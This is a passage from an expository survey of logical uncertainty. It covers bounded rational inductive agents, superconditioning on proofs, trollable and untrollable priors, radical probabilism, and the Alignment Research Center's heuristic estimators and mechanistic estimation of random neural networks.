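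A similar theorem applies to options with unpredictable rewards. If no test the agent can compute picks out days on which an option's reward is above or below its stated average, the BRIA earns at least that average. The result for digits of π is a special case. It assumes that the digits are unpredictable, as does the corresponding theorem about logical inductors.

The last main theorem is about two BRIAs playing a game against each other repeatedly. Each gets at least what it could guarantee itself by a fixed move. For any pattern of play that gives both players more than this minimum, some pair of BRIAs converges to a pattern arbitrarily close to it. BRIAs can therefore learn to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, even though each considers only its present reward, but they can also learn to defect 99% of the time.

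Two simpler theories would not have done as well. Under one, the agent would follow whichever strategy has earned the highest rewards so far. If it happened to test a good strategy on days when all the options were poor, and a bad strategy on days when they were excellent, it would choose the bad one. Promises correct for this because the agent compares the reward each strategy earns with the reward that strategy promised that day.

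In the other theory, which is standard in machine learning, an agent randomises and tries to keep its regret low, where regret is the difference between the reward it got and the reward the best option would have given. Oesterheld and colleagues object with a variant of Newcomb's problem. If the agent takes option A with probability p, then A gives a reward of ¼ + p/2, and B gives p/4 more than A. An agent that always takes A gets ¾ and has a regret of ¼, because B would have given 1. An agent that minimises regret always takes B, which leaves it with no regret but a reward of only ¼, the lowest possible.

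### What the repair leaves out

A BRIA gives one estimate per decision, for the option it takes. It has no probabilities for Goldbach's conjecture or for the sentences that bear on it, and its estimates for related bets need not be consistent. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger criterion could add the coherence of a logical inductor. They also conjecture that a logical inductor with pseudo-random exploration could be used to build a BRIA.

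Like logical inductors, BRIAs are guaranteed to do well only in the long run. A BRIA that has just started need not treat a bet on a digit of π as 50-50. Oesterheld and colleagues argue that no theory could specify how best to use ten hours of computing on an arbitrary problem, or what odds to accept on Goldbach's conjecture.

The theory also requires that the rewards actually arrive. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh point out that earlier decision problems based on logical questions, including some of Oesterheld's, have to give their rewards at a fixed time. They can therefore only involve questions that a limited calculation will settle, which excludes whether π contains infinitely many 7s.

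The auction's allowances limit the losses from bad tests, so the average loss shrinks towards zero, whereas a rule that explores 1% of the time keeps incurring losses forever. Exploration is still not safe, because a single test could do permanent damage. A BRIA learns to maximise its present reward, and the criterion doesn't cover an action's effects on later decisions.

For the same reason, BRIAs do not overcome the obstacle about updatelessness. In Garrabrant's example with the bit b, a hypothesis that recommends taking 10 points when b is 0 always delivers the reward it promises, which raises the agent's estimate on those days to at least 10. If the agent followed the better policy and the predictor came to rely on it, a second hypothesis could promise almost 110 points when b is 1 and deliver them too. The agent's estimates would then average about 60 points, but its rewards would average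 57.5. A BRIA cannot keep overestimating its rewards in this way, so no BRIA can stick to the policy that earns the most.

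## Bayesian updating on proofs as an alternative

LIA sets each day's prices by searching for prices at which a crowd of traders cannot profit. Bayesian reasoners use a much simpler rule, called conditioning. They start with one set of probabilities, the prior, and whenever they learn something, they discard the possibilities it excludes and scale up the rest. For example, someone who gives each value of the 87,653rd digit of π a probability of 10%, and then learns that the digit is even, discards the five odd values and raises each even one to 20%. If a reasoner could update on proofs in the same way, it would not need LIA's market of traders.

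### Worlds that a person has not ruled out

Textbook conditioning considers only logically possible worlds. Every theorem is true in all of them, so a proof rules none out. *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew 2020) develops Ian Hacking's 1967 remedy, which is to admit more worlds. A world is "personally possible" for someone until that person has ruled it out by looking, calculating or thinking in some other way. A set of bets then counts as a Dutch book only if it loses money in every world that is still personally possible. A bookie who has secretly calculated the answer to a bet can still take a customer's money, but this no longer shows that the customer is irrational.

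Pettigrew's main example carries over to π. Take three claims about the digit:

- A: it is even.
- B: it is prime.
- C: it is neither 1 nor 9.

Suppose C is true exactly when A or B is true, but you haven't noticed this. Until you do, all eight combinations of true and false for A, B and C are personally possible, so you may give them any three probabilities, even 50% for A and 30% for C. Once you notice, only four combinations remain, and C must be at least as probable as A and as B, and no more probable than the sum of their probabilities.

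To update, you find weights for the personally possible worlds that reproduce your probabilities, discard the worlds ruled out by what you learned, and scale up the weights of the rest. Suppose your weights are 10% for "even and prime", 40% for "even only", 30% for "prime only" and 20% for "neither". If you learn that the digit is not 2, the only even prime, A falls from 50% to 44%, B from 40% to 33% and C from 80% to 78%. This method, called superconditioning, works even when no sentence in your language expresses what you learned, as when you notice what C amounts to. Pettigrew proves that anyone who plans to update differently is open to a Dutch book that combines bets made before and after learning.

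Daniel Garber's 1983 proposal was aimed at the problem of old evidence. Garber's reasoner has a probability for the claim "theory T entails fact e", and conditions on it when somebody finds the derivation. Suppose e is already certain and the other probabilities are these:

| | T entails e | T does not entail e |
|---|---|---|
| T is true | 20% | 10% |
| T is false | 20% | 50% |

Finding the derivation removes the right-hand column, so the probability of T rises from 30% to 50%. But if the top row were 10% and 20% and the bottom row 40% and 30%, the same discovery would lower it from 30% to 20%. Garber's method shows how an old fact can support a new theory, but it doesn't determine when a given fact should.

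Pettigrew's rules are just as permissive about priors. Nothing in them favours 10% for a digit of π, and they also allow 0 or 100% until you have calculated it. The rules also permit someone to give 50% to each of A, B and C by putting half the weight on a world where A and C are true and B is false, and half on a world where only B is true. On noticing that C means "A or B", this person discards the second world and becomes certain that the digit is even, without having calculated anything.

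The philosopher Sinan Dogramaci objects that requirements of this kind are empty, since any sentence might be false in some world that somebody hasn't ruled out. Pettigrew answers that they still apply to individuals. For example, a logic teacher who has derived a formula many times has ruled out the worlds where it is false, so must be certain of it.

Another worry is that the theory excuses laziness, because people who never think never rule anything out. Hacking and Pettigrew reply with I. J. Good's theorem about the value of information. Suppose a ticket that pays $1 if the digit is a 7 costs 15 cents, and you give this a probability of 10%. Without calculating, you would decline the ticket. If you calculated first, you would expect to buy it 10% of the time and gain 85 cents, so the calculation is worth doing if it costs less than 8.5 cents. This explains why people blame a logic teacher,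 but not a beginner, for doubting an easy theorem. However, the answer depends on the prior. Someone who gives the 7 a probability of zero expects to gain nothing by calculating, and has broken none of Pettigrew's rules.

### How to troll a mathematician

A computer would need a specific, computable prior. Mercier and colleagues confirm that such a prior cannot be coherent from the start. A natural compromise is a prior that obeys only propositional logic, like the plausible worlds of logical induction, and leaves the reasoner to learn everything else from proofs. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* (Demski, 2016) proves that this reasoner's beliefs may never settle. A "troll" who shows it only true theorems can push its belief in a sentence up and down forever by choosing which ones to show and when.

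The simplest version of the argument, which is mainly Garrabrant's, assumes that the reasoner

- has a prior that a program can compute
- obeys propositional logic
- gives no theorem of Peano arithmetic a probability of zero
- conditions on each theorem it sees.

The proof relies on the fact that no program that always halts can answer "yes" to every theorem of arithmetic and "no" to every sentence that arithmetic refutes, even if it may give any answer to all other sentences. If there were such a program, we could ask it about the sentence "the program answers no to this sentence". Because the program halts, arithmetic can prove which answer it gives by a step-by-step calculation of its run. If the answer is no, the sentence is a theorem, so the answer should have been yes. If the answer is yes, arithmetic refutes the sentence, so the answer should have been no.

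Let x be a sentence the reasoner is unsure about. Consider a program that answers "yes" to a sentence whenever the reasoner's probability for it, given x, is above one half. This program must give the wrong answer for some theorem or some refutable sentence. If it is wrong about a theorem, that theorem has a probability of at most one half given x. If it is wrong about a refutable sentence, that sentence has a probability above one half given x, so its negation is a theorem with a probability below one half. In both cases, the reasoner gives some theorem t a probability of at most one half given x.

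The troll finds t and shows the reasoner the theorem "x implies t", which is provable because t is. This excludes the possibilities in which x is true and t is false, which make up at least half of x's probability, but none of those in which x is false. The odds on x therefore fall by at least half. If x starts at 50%, its probability is at most 33% after one such theorem, 20% after two, and 0.1% after ten.

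The updated probabilities still satisfy all the assumptions, so the troll can do this again and again. To push x back up, the troll does the same thing to "not x". If each theorem exactly halves the odds of "not x", 20 theorems of the form "not x implies t" will raise the probability of x from 0.1% to 99.9%.

Demski gives a real example of the same reaction. The axiom of choice, a standard assumption of set theory, implies that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size, a result called the Banach–Tarski paradox. People who learn this may come to doubt the axiom.

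Some sentences may reach a probability of exactly 0 or 1 and stay there, but not all of them can. If they all did, a program could wait for each sentence to reach 0 or 1 and so separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which no program can do. So there are always some sentences whose probabilities a troll can keep changing.

Besides sentences that no proof will ever settle, the troll can mislead the reasoner about sentences that arithmetic does settle, such as a claim about a digit of π, for as long as it withholds the calculation. Demski was more concerned that reasoners might troll themselves. A theorem prover that works in an arbitrary order could produce a misleading series of proofs by accident, so the reasoner would need some principle for deciding which proofs to look for next.

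Demski had hoped to keep conditioning because a reasoner can endorse it in advance. A reasoner that expects to revise its beliefs by another rule has a reason to rewrite itself. Demski's own version of the theorem applied to a reasoner that conditions on "t is provable" instead of on t, within a logic where whatever is provable is true. Conditioning on provability changes which sentences a troll can move, but doesn't stop the trolling. A month later, in *Questioning GLS-Coherence*, Demski called using that logic to model limited reasoners "highly questionable".

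Someone at MIRI suggested that the reasoner should take the source of the theorems into account. If you know that someone is picking out red balls to show you, you don't conclude that most of the balls in the pit are red. Demski's follow-up, *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It*, argues against this kind of solution and finds that trolling is fairly easy. Even if a weak troll can't find theorems that halve the odds, it can cut them about a thousandfold with 66 theorems that each reduce them by a tenth.

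### Eisenstat's prior

In January 2018 Demski announced that Sam Eisenstat had found a prior that no troll can manipulate in this way. Demski described it in *An Untrollable Mathematician* and then, with hand-drawn pictures, in *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*. It starts from a fixed distribution, μ, that gives every sentence some chance of selection. Imagine that nature uses μ to write an endless list:

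1. Draw a sentence at random from μ.
2. If propositional logic alone shows that it contradicts the sentences already on the list, throw it away. Otherwise, add it to the list.
3. Go back to step 1.

The probability of a sentence is the chance that it appears anywhere on the list. Demski had already used this kind of random drawing in an earlier prior. Eisenstat treated the list as the order in which the reasoner learns things. When the first theorem arrives, the reasoner conditions on "this theorem is first on the list", which is more specific than "this theorem is true". The rest of the list is then a new series of draws that must not contradict what is already there.

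Suppose μ draws x 1% of the time, and nothing on the list so far settles whether x is true. Then x has at least a 1% chance of being next on the list, so its probability cannot fall below 1%. If μ also draws "not x" 1% of the time, the probability of x cannot exceed 99%. These limits hold no matter which theorems the troll has shown.

The theorem "x implies t" still lowers the probability of x, because once the theorem is on the list, drawing "not t" rules out x. If μ draws t and "not t" 0.5% of the time each, and no other sentences bear on x, the theorem lowers the probability of x from 50% to about 42%. But μ's probabilities for all sentences sum to 100%, so the troll soon has to use sentences that μ rarely draws. If μ draws t and "not t" only 0.05% of the time each, the theorem lowers the probability of x from 50% to 48.8%.

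Beliefs converge for the same reason. Some finite set of sentences, including x and "not x", is large enough that μ draws from outside it only 0.01% of the time. Since μ draws x 1% of the time, there is about a 99% chance it draws x before anything outside the set. Then x either joins the list or contradicts it, which settles the question. Sentences outside the set can therefore change the probability of x by only about one percentage point.

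The sentences in the set can be true or false in only finitely many combinations, so after some day theorems will rule out no more of them. From then on, the probability of x varies by no more than about one percentage point. A larger set gives a smaller margin, so the probability converges. The limit depends on which theorems eventually arrive, but not on their order.

One commenter objected that the prior is still trollable in a weaker sense. At most 100 sentences can have a 1% chance under μ, so for nearly all sentences the minimum is tiny, and a troll could swing their probabilities between 5% and 95%. This is a good objection to relying on the minimum, but the convergence result is stronger because it covers every sentence and means that such swings must eventually stop. The argument also gives a calculable limit on the number of swings, because each swing of much more than a percentage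 point requires theorems to rule out at least one more combination. But n sentences have 2^n combinations, so the limit would be far too large to be useful.

### What the prior fails to learn

Logical inductors also resist trolls. A troll that follows a program is a deductive process, and a logical inductor's prices converge whichever deductive process supplies the theorems.

| | Logical inductor | Eisenstat's prior |
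|---|---|---|
| Convergence | For every computable deductive process | For every order of theorems |
| Limits for sentences the theory never settles | May depend on the order of theorems | Do not depend on the order |
| Coherence on a given day | Approximate | Exact as far as propositional logic goes |
| Coherence in the limit | Yes | Yes, if every theorem eventually arrives |
| Learning patterns ahead of proof | Any pattern that a fast trader can exploit | No such guarantee |
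| Computability | A program calculates each day's prices | A program calculates any probability as accurately as required |

Eisenstat's prior has a serious weakness with patterns. Suppose a program outputs 1 for 90% of inputs and 0 for the rest, in no order that a fast reasoner can detect. A logical inductor learns this frequency. Eisenstat's prior treats each new theorem as another draw from the same μ, however many outputs it has already seen, so if μ favours neither answer, a reasoner using this prior cannot learn the 90%. The reasoner can give 10% to each value of a digit of π once it knows that exactly one value is correct, but only if μ treats the ten values alike. The 10% then comes from the designer's choice of μ, and seeing a million earlier digits would not change it.

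The prior also fails to account for trolls. After a troll has hand-picked a thousand theorems, the reasoner still expects the next one to be a random draw from μ.

In 2018 Demski hoped that other simple sampling processes would have more of the desired properties, but described logical induction as "still the gold standard". Demski later called Eisenstat's prior dumb, and suspected that any other computable prior that avoids the problem would be just as dumb. If that is right, a reasoner that learns from proofs by conditioning cannot both settle on stable beliefs and learn much from experience.

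### Changing your mind without new evidence

In a June 2020 talk, Demski drew the broader lesson from logical induction that beliefs can change rationally without conditioning. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey had reached a similar view decades earlier, apparently without any interest in logical uncertainty, and named it radical probabilism. In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, Jeffrey calls himself a Bayesian, though not by the definitions of Hacking and some others.

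According to Richard Bradley's *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning*, conditioning is appropriate when you become certain of something and your conditional beliefs stay the same. Richard Jeffrey thought that neither condition always holds. Suppose a rough calculation leaves you 80% sure that a digit of π is even. If your conditional beliefs haven't changed, each even value now has a probability of 16% and each odd value 4%. This update follows Jeffrey's generalisation of conditioning, which he did not consider compulsory either. With more thought, you might also change your mind about how likely an 8 is if the digit is even.

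Logical inductors can change their beliefs without Bayesian updating. When traders push up prices that have been too low on average, the inductor has not observed any new sentence that accounts for the rise in a particular price. MarketMaker sets all the prices together, rather than multiplying each old price by the strength of some piece of evidence.

A Dutch book argument supports conditioning, but it assumes the bookie knows how you will respond to whatever you learn. Demski accepts that if you know your own plan for updating, it should be conditioning or Jeffrey's generalisation of it. A reasoner who can't predict the result of a long calculation has no such plan. Other bets still constrain this reasoner, such as those that make a logical inductor's prices settle and become calibrated.

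Conditioning alone doesn't guarantee that beliefs will settle, even about coins. Suppose you think a coin lands heads either one third or two thirds of the time, and give each hypothesis 50%, but the coin is fair. Whenever the numbers of heads and tails are equal, you are back at 50% for each, and the next toss moves one hypothesis to 67% and the other to 33%. With a fair coin this happens infinitely often.

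A Bayesian would reply that this prior rules out a fair coin in advance and should be replaced with a better one. Demski answers that the real world is always larger than any hypothesis a reasoner can consider. But Demski isn't sure which side would win if one kept inventing sequences the prior handles badly and the other kept adding hypotheses to cover them.

A commenter pointed out that a bookie with much more computing power could work out LIA's future prices and exploit them, because LIA follows a fixed program. Demski answers that only bookies with efficiently computable strategies count. This restriction is reasonable, but it makes the case for radical probabilism depend on the same choice of traders as the logical induction criterion.

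Others point out that any change of belief can be described as conditioning on suitable evidence, provided that no probability rises from zero. Superconditioning is similar, but the evidence is something the reasoner has no sentence for. Demski agrees, but replies that one has to know the new probabilities before one can work out which evidence would have produced them, so Bayes' theorem describes the change but doesn't help to calculate it.

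Eisenstat's prior weakens one argument for radical probabilism. The prior is updated only by conditioning, yet its probabilities converge and are coherent in the limit, so a reasoner can have both properties without giving up conditioning. The stronger argument for giving it up is that logical inductors also learn patterns, but Demski only suspected, and did not prove, that no computable prior could match them.

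## Heuristic estimators as an alternative

Logical inductors and Eisenstat's prior both revise their probabilities when they receive a new theorem. Mathematicians also revise theirs in response to arguments that aren't proofs. For example, number theorists have long been confident of the twin prime conjecture, largely because of a short calculation that treats the primes as if they were randomly distributed. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) asked whether a program could weigh such arguments the way a proof checker checks proofs. They worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety group that Christiano founded.

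### Independent until shown otherwise

The calculation depends on a default rule, the presumption of independence. If you have probabilities for A and for B but know nothing about how A and B are related, you multiply them to estimate the probability of both. If you later notice a connection, you revise the estimate.

A number near N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. Near one million, this is about 7%. Under the presumption of independence, x and x + 2 are both prime with probability about 1/(ln N)² for x near N, or about 0.5% near one million. Adding up these probabilities for every x below a million gives about 6,250 pairs of twin primes.

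Whether x is prime affects how likely x + 2 is to be divisible by smaller primes. If x is a prime above 2, then x and x + 2 are both odd, which doubles the chance that x + 2 is prime. But if x is a prime above 3, it is not a multiple of 3, which raises the chance that x + 2 is a multiple of 3 from 1/3 to 1/2 and so multiplies the estimate by 3/4. Divisibility by each larger prime requires a similar but smaller correction.

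| Connections taken into account | Estimated pairs below one million |
|---|---|
| None | 6,250 |
| Divisibility by 2 | 12,490 |
| Divisibility by 2 and 3 | 9,370 |
| Divisibility by 2, 3 and 5 | 8,780 |
| Divisibility by every prime | 8,250 |

The true number is 8,169. The correction for 2 is perfectly valid, yet on its own it makes the estimate worse.

The expected number of pairs grows without limit as N grows, so applying the presumption again gives the twin prime conjecture a probability of 100%. Without the corrections, the same reasoning also gives 100% to the false claim that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 1. One number in any such pair is even, so the only example is 2 and 3. Christiano and colleagues explain that these probabilities account only for chance, and leave out the possibility that somebody has overlooked a connection.

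Fermat's last theorem shows how large a revision can be. For fourth powers, the presumption gives a 2.8% chance that a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Ruling out a = 6 by calculation lowers this to 2.3%. Any solution whose numbers share a factor comes from a smaller solution, and accounting for this lowers the probability to 1.4%. Two more corrections raise it to 2.2%. For cubes, the presumption gives a probability of 100%, with about three solutions expected among numbers up to a million, but there are none. A formula turns any solution for cubes into a larger one, and further analysis shows that every large solution would have to arise this way from a smaller one. Ruling out small solutions then lowers the probability from 100% to 0.

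### What goes in and what comes out

A heuristic estimator is a fast program that takes a precise expression for a number Y and a set Π of formal arguments. Its output, written G(Y | Π), is a best guess at Y based on those arguments. If Y is 1 when a sentence is true and 0 when it is false, the output is a probability for that sentence. Like a proof checker, the estimator doesn't search for arguments itself, but it always returns a number, while a proof checker can't confirm a statement without a complete proof.

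*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of estimating Y, the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101 through √120. With no reason to favour any value from 0 to 9, the expected value of each digit is 4.5, so the estimate for all twenty is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 changes the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 brings it back to 90. After all twenty proofs, the estimate is 78, the exact value of Y.

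The 2022 paper asks for six properties:

- **Constants.** The estimate of a fixed number is that number.
- **Linearity.** The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
- **Respect for proofs.** Anyone who can prove that Y is at least 0 can supply an argument that keeps the estimate at 0 or above, whatever other arguments are present.
- **Irrelevance.** An argument that has no bearing on Y leaves the estimate alone.
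- **Repetition and order.** Repeating or rearranging the arguments makes no difference.
- **Presumption of independence.** If no argument connects X and Y, the estimate of XY is the estimate of X times the estimate of Y.

The properties of irrelevance and independence have only been stated informally so far. Even the formally stated properties, such as linearity, exclude some obvious candidates. Suppose an estimator returns the midpoint of whatever bounds someone has proved for a quantity. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, and suppose nothing else is known about them. The estimator then gives ½ to each of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). Those estimates add up to 2, but the four quantities always add up to 1, so the estimator is not linear.

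### Track records and reasons

A logical inductor would not raise its probability for the twin prime conjecture just because somebody found the calculation above. Christiano and colleagues accept that it would eventually give such calculations weight, after they had predicted well in other cases. In LIA, traders who relied on them would make money. A heuristic estimator is supposed to adjust its estimate immediately, based on the steps of the calculation. The 2024 paper calls the inductor's reasoning inductive and the estimator's deductive.

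Deductive and inductive estimates can differ enormously. Suppose S is a sum of 2^256 terms, each with an estimated value of 0, and 1,000 randomly chosen terms all turn out to equal 7. A deductive estimator updates only those 1,000 terms, so its estimate of S rises from 0 to 7,000. An inductive reasoner concludes that the other terms are probably 7 as well, and raises its estimate to about 7 × 2^256. The inductive estimate is plainly better here, but it doesn't explain why the terms are all 7, and it depends on the sample being representative.

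For some questions, there is no sample to learn from. One example is whether any 256-bit input to SHA-256, a standard function for scrambling data, produces an output of 256 zeros. If the output bits behave like independent coin tosses, each input has a 2^(−256) chance of doing so, and there are 2^256 inputs, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. Nobody could check this by trying inputs. A logical inductor might arrive at a similar figure after seeing many scrambling functions small enough to search completely, but it would have to assume that SHA-256 resembles them. The deductive argument is based on SHA-256 itself, and its estimate would change only if someone found a connection between the bits.

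ARC's practical concern is AI systems that fail very rarely, or only in circumstances that no test has reproduced. Finding a failure that happens with probability p takes about 1/p random tests, so passing a thousand tests is little evidence against a one-in-a-billion disaster.

Track records still matter in choosing an estimator. Christiano and colleagues propose judging candidates on a private collection of questions whose answers mathematicians are already confident about. They also describe themselves as being in the inductor's position, because they have noticed that a type of reasoning often predicts well and want to write down its rules. An estimator's rules would therefore earn trust through results, much as a trader does. That trust would then extend to each new estimate, even without a record of similar cases.

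### Combining arguments

Multiplying probabilities gives wrong answers even in tiny circuits. In one example from the 2022 paper, two AND gates feed a gate that outputs 1 when exactly one of them does. If the AND gates were independent and each output 1 with probability 3/8, the circuit would output 1 with probability 2 × 3/8 × 5/8, about 47%. The true figure is 25%, because the AND gates share an input and so tend to output the same value.

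The natural fix is to track correlations. Christiano and colleagues describe a method, cumulant propagation, that works through a circuit gate by gate. It records the average of each quantity, the covariances (which measure how pairs of quantities vary together) and, optionally, the relationships among three or more quantities that pairs do not account for. These numbers are called cumulants. An argument determines which cumulants the method tracks, and the method treats the rest as zero.

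Cumulant propagation has all the desired properties except respect for proofs. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, and the covariance of Y with each of the others is 0.9. If nobody has calculated the covariance of X and Z, the method sets it to 0 and estimates the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² as 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −1.2, which is impossible because a square cannot have a negative average. Resetting the estimate to 0 would discard the information the arguments provided, and a simple version of this fix breaks linearity. A better default in this small case is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which is probably close to the true covariance because X and Z both follow Y closely. It makes the estimate 0.42. The researchers didn't know how to extend this default to relationships among many quantities without an exponential amount of computation.

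Separate arguments about the same quantity are also hard to merge. The permanent of a square grid of numbers is the sum of all the products that take one number from each row and each column. For the grid with rows 1, 2 and 3, 4, it is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, but no fast method is known for large grids. An estimate using only the row totals gives 10.5, one using only the column totals gives 12, and one using only the grand total gives 12.5. With a further presumption of independence, we can combine them by multiplying the row and column estimates and dividing by the grand-total estimate. This gives 10.08, which is much closer to the true value than any of the three.

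In 2024 Christiano and colleagues looked for a property that would pick out good merges in general. Their guiding idea was that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Before it has seen the proof about √101, the estimator's value for the sum of digits is 90, so its estimate of the value it will give after seeing the proof should also be 90. In symbols, if the arguments Π′ are among the arguments Π, then

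G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

They call this iterated estimation, after the law of iterated expectations in probability theory. Logical inductors come to satisfy a similar property. But the equation is of little use to a designer, because an estimator might satisfy it by recognising expressions of this form and returning the required number, and because even the simplest instance includes the estimator's own program.

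The researchers therefore tried accuracy, a property they could test from outside. A merge is accurate if, over some chosen distribution of problems, its errors average zero and are uncorrelated with the estimates that went into it. Accuracy was hard to achieve on both problems they studied. One was to estimate the average product of many normally distributed quantities, which is a huge sum. Given two partial sums, finding the weights for an accurate linear merge is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of an arbitrary logic puzzle. They conjecture that no fast method of any kind produces an exactly accurate merge. Approximate merges are feasible when the partial sums don't overlap too strongly.

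The other problem was estimating the permanent. Accurate merging is easy for this problem, but it gives a negative estimate for some grids with no negative numbers, such as a 3 × 3 grid with one 1 and eight 0s. The merge that gave 10.08 can't give a negative estimate for such grids, but it isn't accurate. Accuracy also depends on an arbitrary choice of distribution, as Kosoy's optimal estimators do. The researchers gave up on accuracy as a substitute for iterated estimation and had no other property to propose. Eric Neyman had meanwhile found an algorithm for circuits that is linear and respects proofs, but uninformative arguments can change its estimates.

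### Cherry-picked arguments

A heuristic estimator relies on whatever arguments it is given, so people can manipulate it by choosing which arguments to supply. Suppose Y is a sum of 1,000 terms, each +1 or −1, and the true total is 0. With no arguments, the estimate is 0. Someone who supplies calculations of only the 500 positive terms can raise the estimate to 500 without stating anything false.

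Christiano and colleagues describe an infinite sum, Y, that has a finite value although its positive terms alone add up to infinity and its negative terms to minus infinity. However many terms a heuristic estimator has already taken into account, someone can select further terms that push its estimate as high or as low as they like. Having an opponent argue the other side may not help. Suppose a third of the terms are positive and, before a gradually shrinking weight is applied, twice the size of the negative ones. If the two sides take turns presenting one term each, the estimate can go to infinity. Even a proof that Y lies between −1 and 1 doesn't guarantee that the estimates converge.

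Demski's trolls exploit the same weakness in a reasoner that conditions on theorems, though not in a logical inductor. To correct for selection, an estimator would need beliefs about who chose its arguments and why, and the definition doesn't include such beliefs. The researchers hope that only badly behaved quantities cause this trouble, and say that the project would be in doubt if ordinary ones did too. Surprise accounting, a proposal by ARC's Jacob Hilton, penalises an argument for every calculation it contains. In a search for arguments, this would favour a short explanation over a long list of selected terms, but it wouldn't stop an estimator from being fooled.

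### Coincidences that need a reason

The programme also assumes that suitable arguments exist. In 1853 Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 slightly more often than a remainder of 1. Number theorists later found a heuristic explanation. ARC is betting that this case is typical, and that striking regularities have explanations even when they have no proof.

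The consistency of set theory is a difficult case for heuristic estimators. If each possible proof had its own small chance of reaching a contradiction, some proof almost certainly would, so an estimator would need a reason to expect consistency. The 2022 paper suggests that the special structure of the axioms may provide one, but concludes that it is too early to tell.

The Alignment Research Center's 2025 paper *A computational no-coincidence principle* starts from a similar idea by the mathematician Timothy Gowers. Gowers asked why mathematicians believed, without proof, that every digit appears equally often in π. He answered that there is no sign of any reason for an imbalance, least of all one that would not show up in the first million digits, and that an imbalance without a reason would be an outrageous coincidence.

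ARC turned this into a conjecture about reversible circuits, which send each string of bits to a different string of the same length. For a circuit on 30 bits, one can ask whether any input ending in ten zeros has an output that also ends in ten zeros. About a million inputs end in ten zeros, and a random circuit should send about one in 1,024 of them, or roughly a thousand, to such an output. The chance that it sends none is around 1 in 10^445.

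The conjecture is that a fast program can recognise reasons for coincidences like this one. For every circuit with no such input, some short string of advice makes the program accept the circuit, while nearly all random circuits are rejected whatever the advice. The advice doesn't have to be a proof, so the program may occasionally accept a circuit by mistake. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) shows that, given one extra assumption, a weak form of the conjecture implies much stronger forms.

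Small coincidences can happen without a reason. Hilton points out that ten bits can specify about a thousand possibilities, so if each has a 1% chance, about ten will happen by luck. If the conjecture is true, a checker for this one property exists, but it would not be a general estimator, and the conjecture gives no method for finding the advice the checker needs.

### Estimating a network without running it

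In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) narrowed its goal to beating random sampling at estimating how a neural network behaves on average. Eric Neyman's *ARC progress update* (2025) credits this change with most of the group's rapid progress that year. The work is guided by a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. *Low probability estimation*, a talk about the work, presents it as the claim that an algorithm that uses the network's structure should be able to estimate any quantity that random sampling can, at least as well. The algorithm may need an explanation of the network as an additional input. According to ARC's *Competing with sampling*, this explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, because only the algorithm has to read it.

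*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) achieved the goal for one simple type of network. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer mixes the numbers using a grid of weights, then applies a simple function to each result, such as replacing negative numbers with 0. The task is to take one particular network with random weights and estimate its average output over random inputs.

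Sampling needs about 1/ε² runs for a typical error of ε, and each run takes about n² steps, so the total is about n²/ε². The new algorithm uses an improved version of cumulant propagation to carry a summary of the numbers' distribution from layer to layer, without ever running the network. It tracks higher-order cumulants when the target error is smaller. It takes about n/ε² steps, which is faster than sampling by a factor of n.

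The proof requires that the number of layers stays fixed as n grows, that the simple functions are polynomials, and that the squared error is at most about 1/n². Its guarantee is for the average over random weights. Wu and colleagues also tested the method outside these conditions, on networks with four hidden layers of width 256 that replace negative numbers with 0. The best versions beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100.

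The advantage was greater for rare events. Using as much computation as N sampling runs, the algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N with an error below 30%. If N were 10,000, such a probability would be one in a million, and sampling would miss the event about 99% of the time.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes the limits of its algorithm. The algorithm often takes more wall-clock time than sampling because nobody has yet tuned it for real hardware. Matching sampling when depth grows in proportion to width is an open problem. The main limit is that the method relies on random weights. Training can make particular higher-order relationships important, and ARC expects an algorithm for trained networks to need advice about which ones to track.

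The result is good evidence that reasoning from structure can beat counting cases. But weights drawn independently at random are about the most favourable setting for a presumption of independence. The algorithm's only inputs are the weights and a target error, so it doesn't have to merge arguments from different sources or handle selected ones, the problems that stopped the general programme.

### Two different questions

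A working estimator would not replace logical induction. It would estimate how likely a statement is given a particular set of arguments, whereas a logical inductor is meant to give the probability one should assign all things considered. Before anyone had found the formula for cubes, an estimator would have given Fermat's equation for cubes a 100% chance of having a solution. Anyone taking bets on it would also have wanted to know how often such arguments turn out to be incomplete, and logical inductors are built to learn from that kind of track record.

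A fast heuristic estimator, combined with a program that searches for arguments, could be one of the traders in LIA's market, and would gain influence if its estimates were good. Christiano and colleagues make a related comparison with a neural network trained to predict which mathematical statements are true. The network might eventually become a good heuristic estimator, and they aim to describe what it would have learned rather than how to train it.

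An estimator could also supply a market's early prices, which the logical induction criterion does not constrain. For the 87,653rd digit of π, an estimator with no relevant arguments would assign each possible value a probability of 10% on the first day, without waiting for other digits to be computed.

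## Who has used logical induction since 2016

The work that builds most directly on logical inductors since 2016 has come from Garrabrant and a few researchers who comment on one another's posts, such as Demski, Appel and Eisenstat. They proved further theorems about logical inductors and tried to incorporate them into a decision theory. Logical induction has had less influence outside this group. Some authors mention it as a promising idea or borrow a definition from it, and others have arrived at something similar by a different method.

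### The first readers

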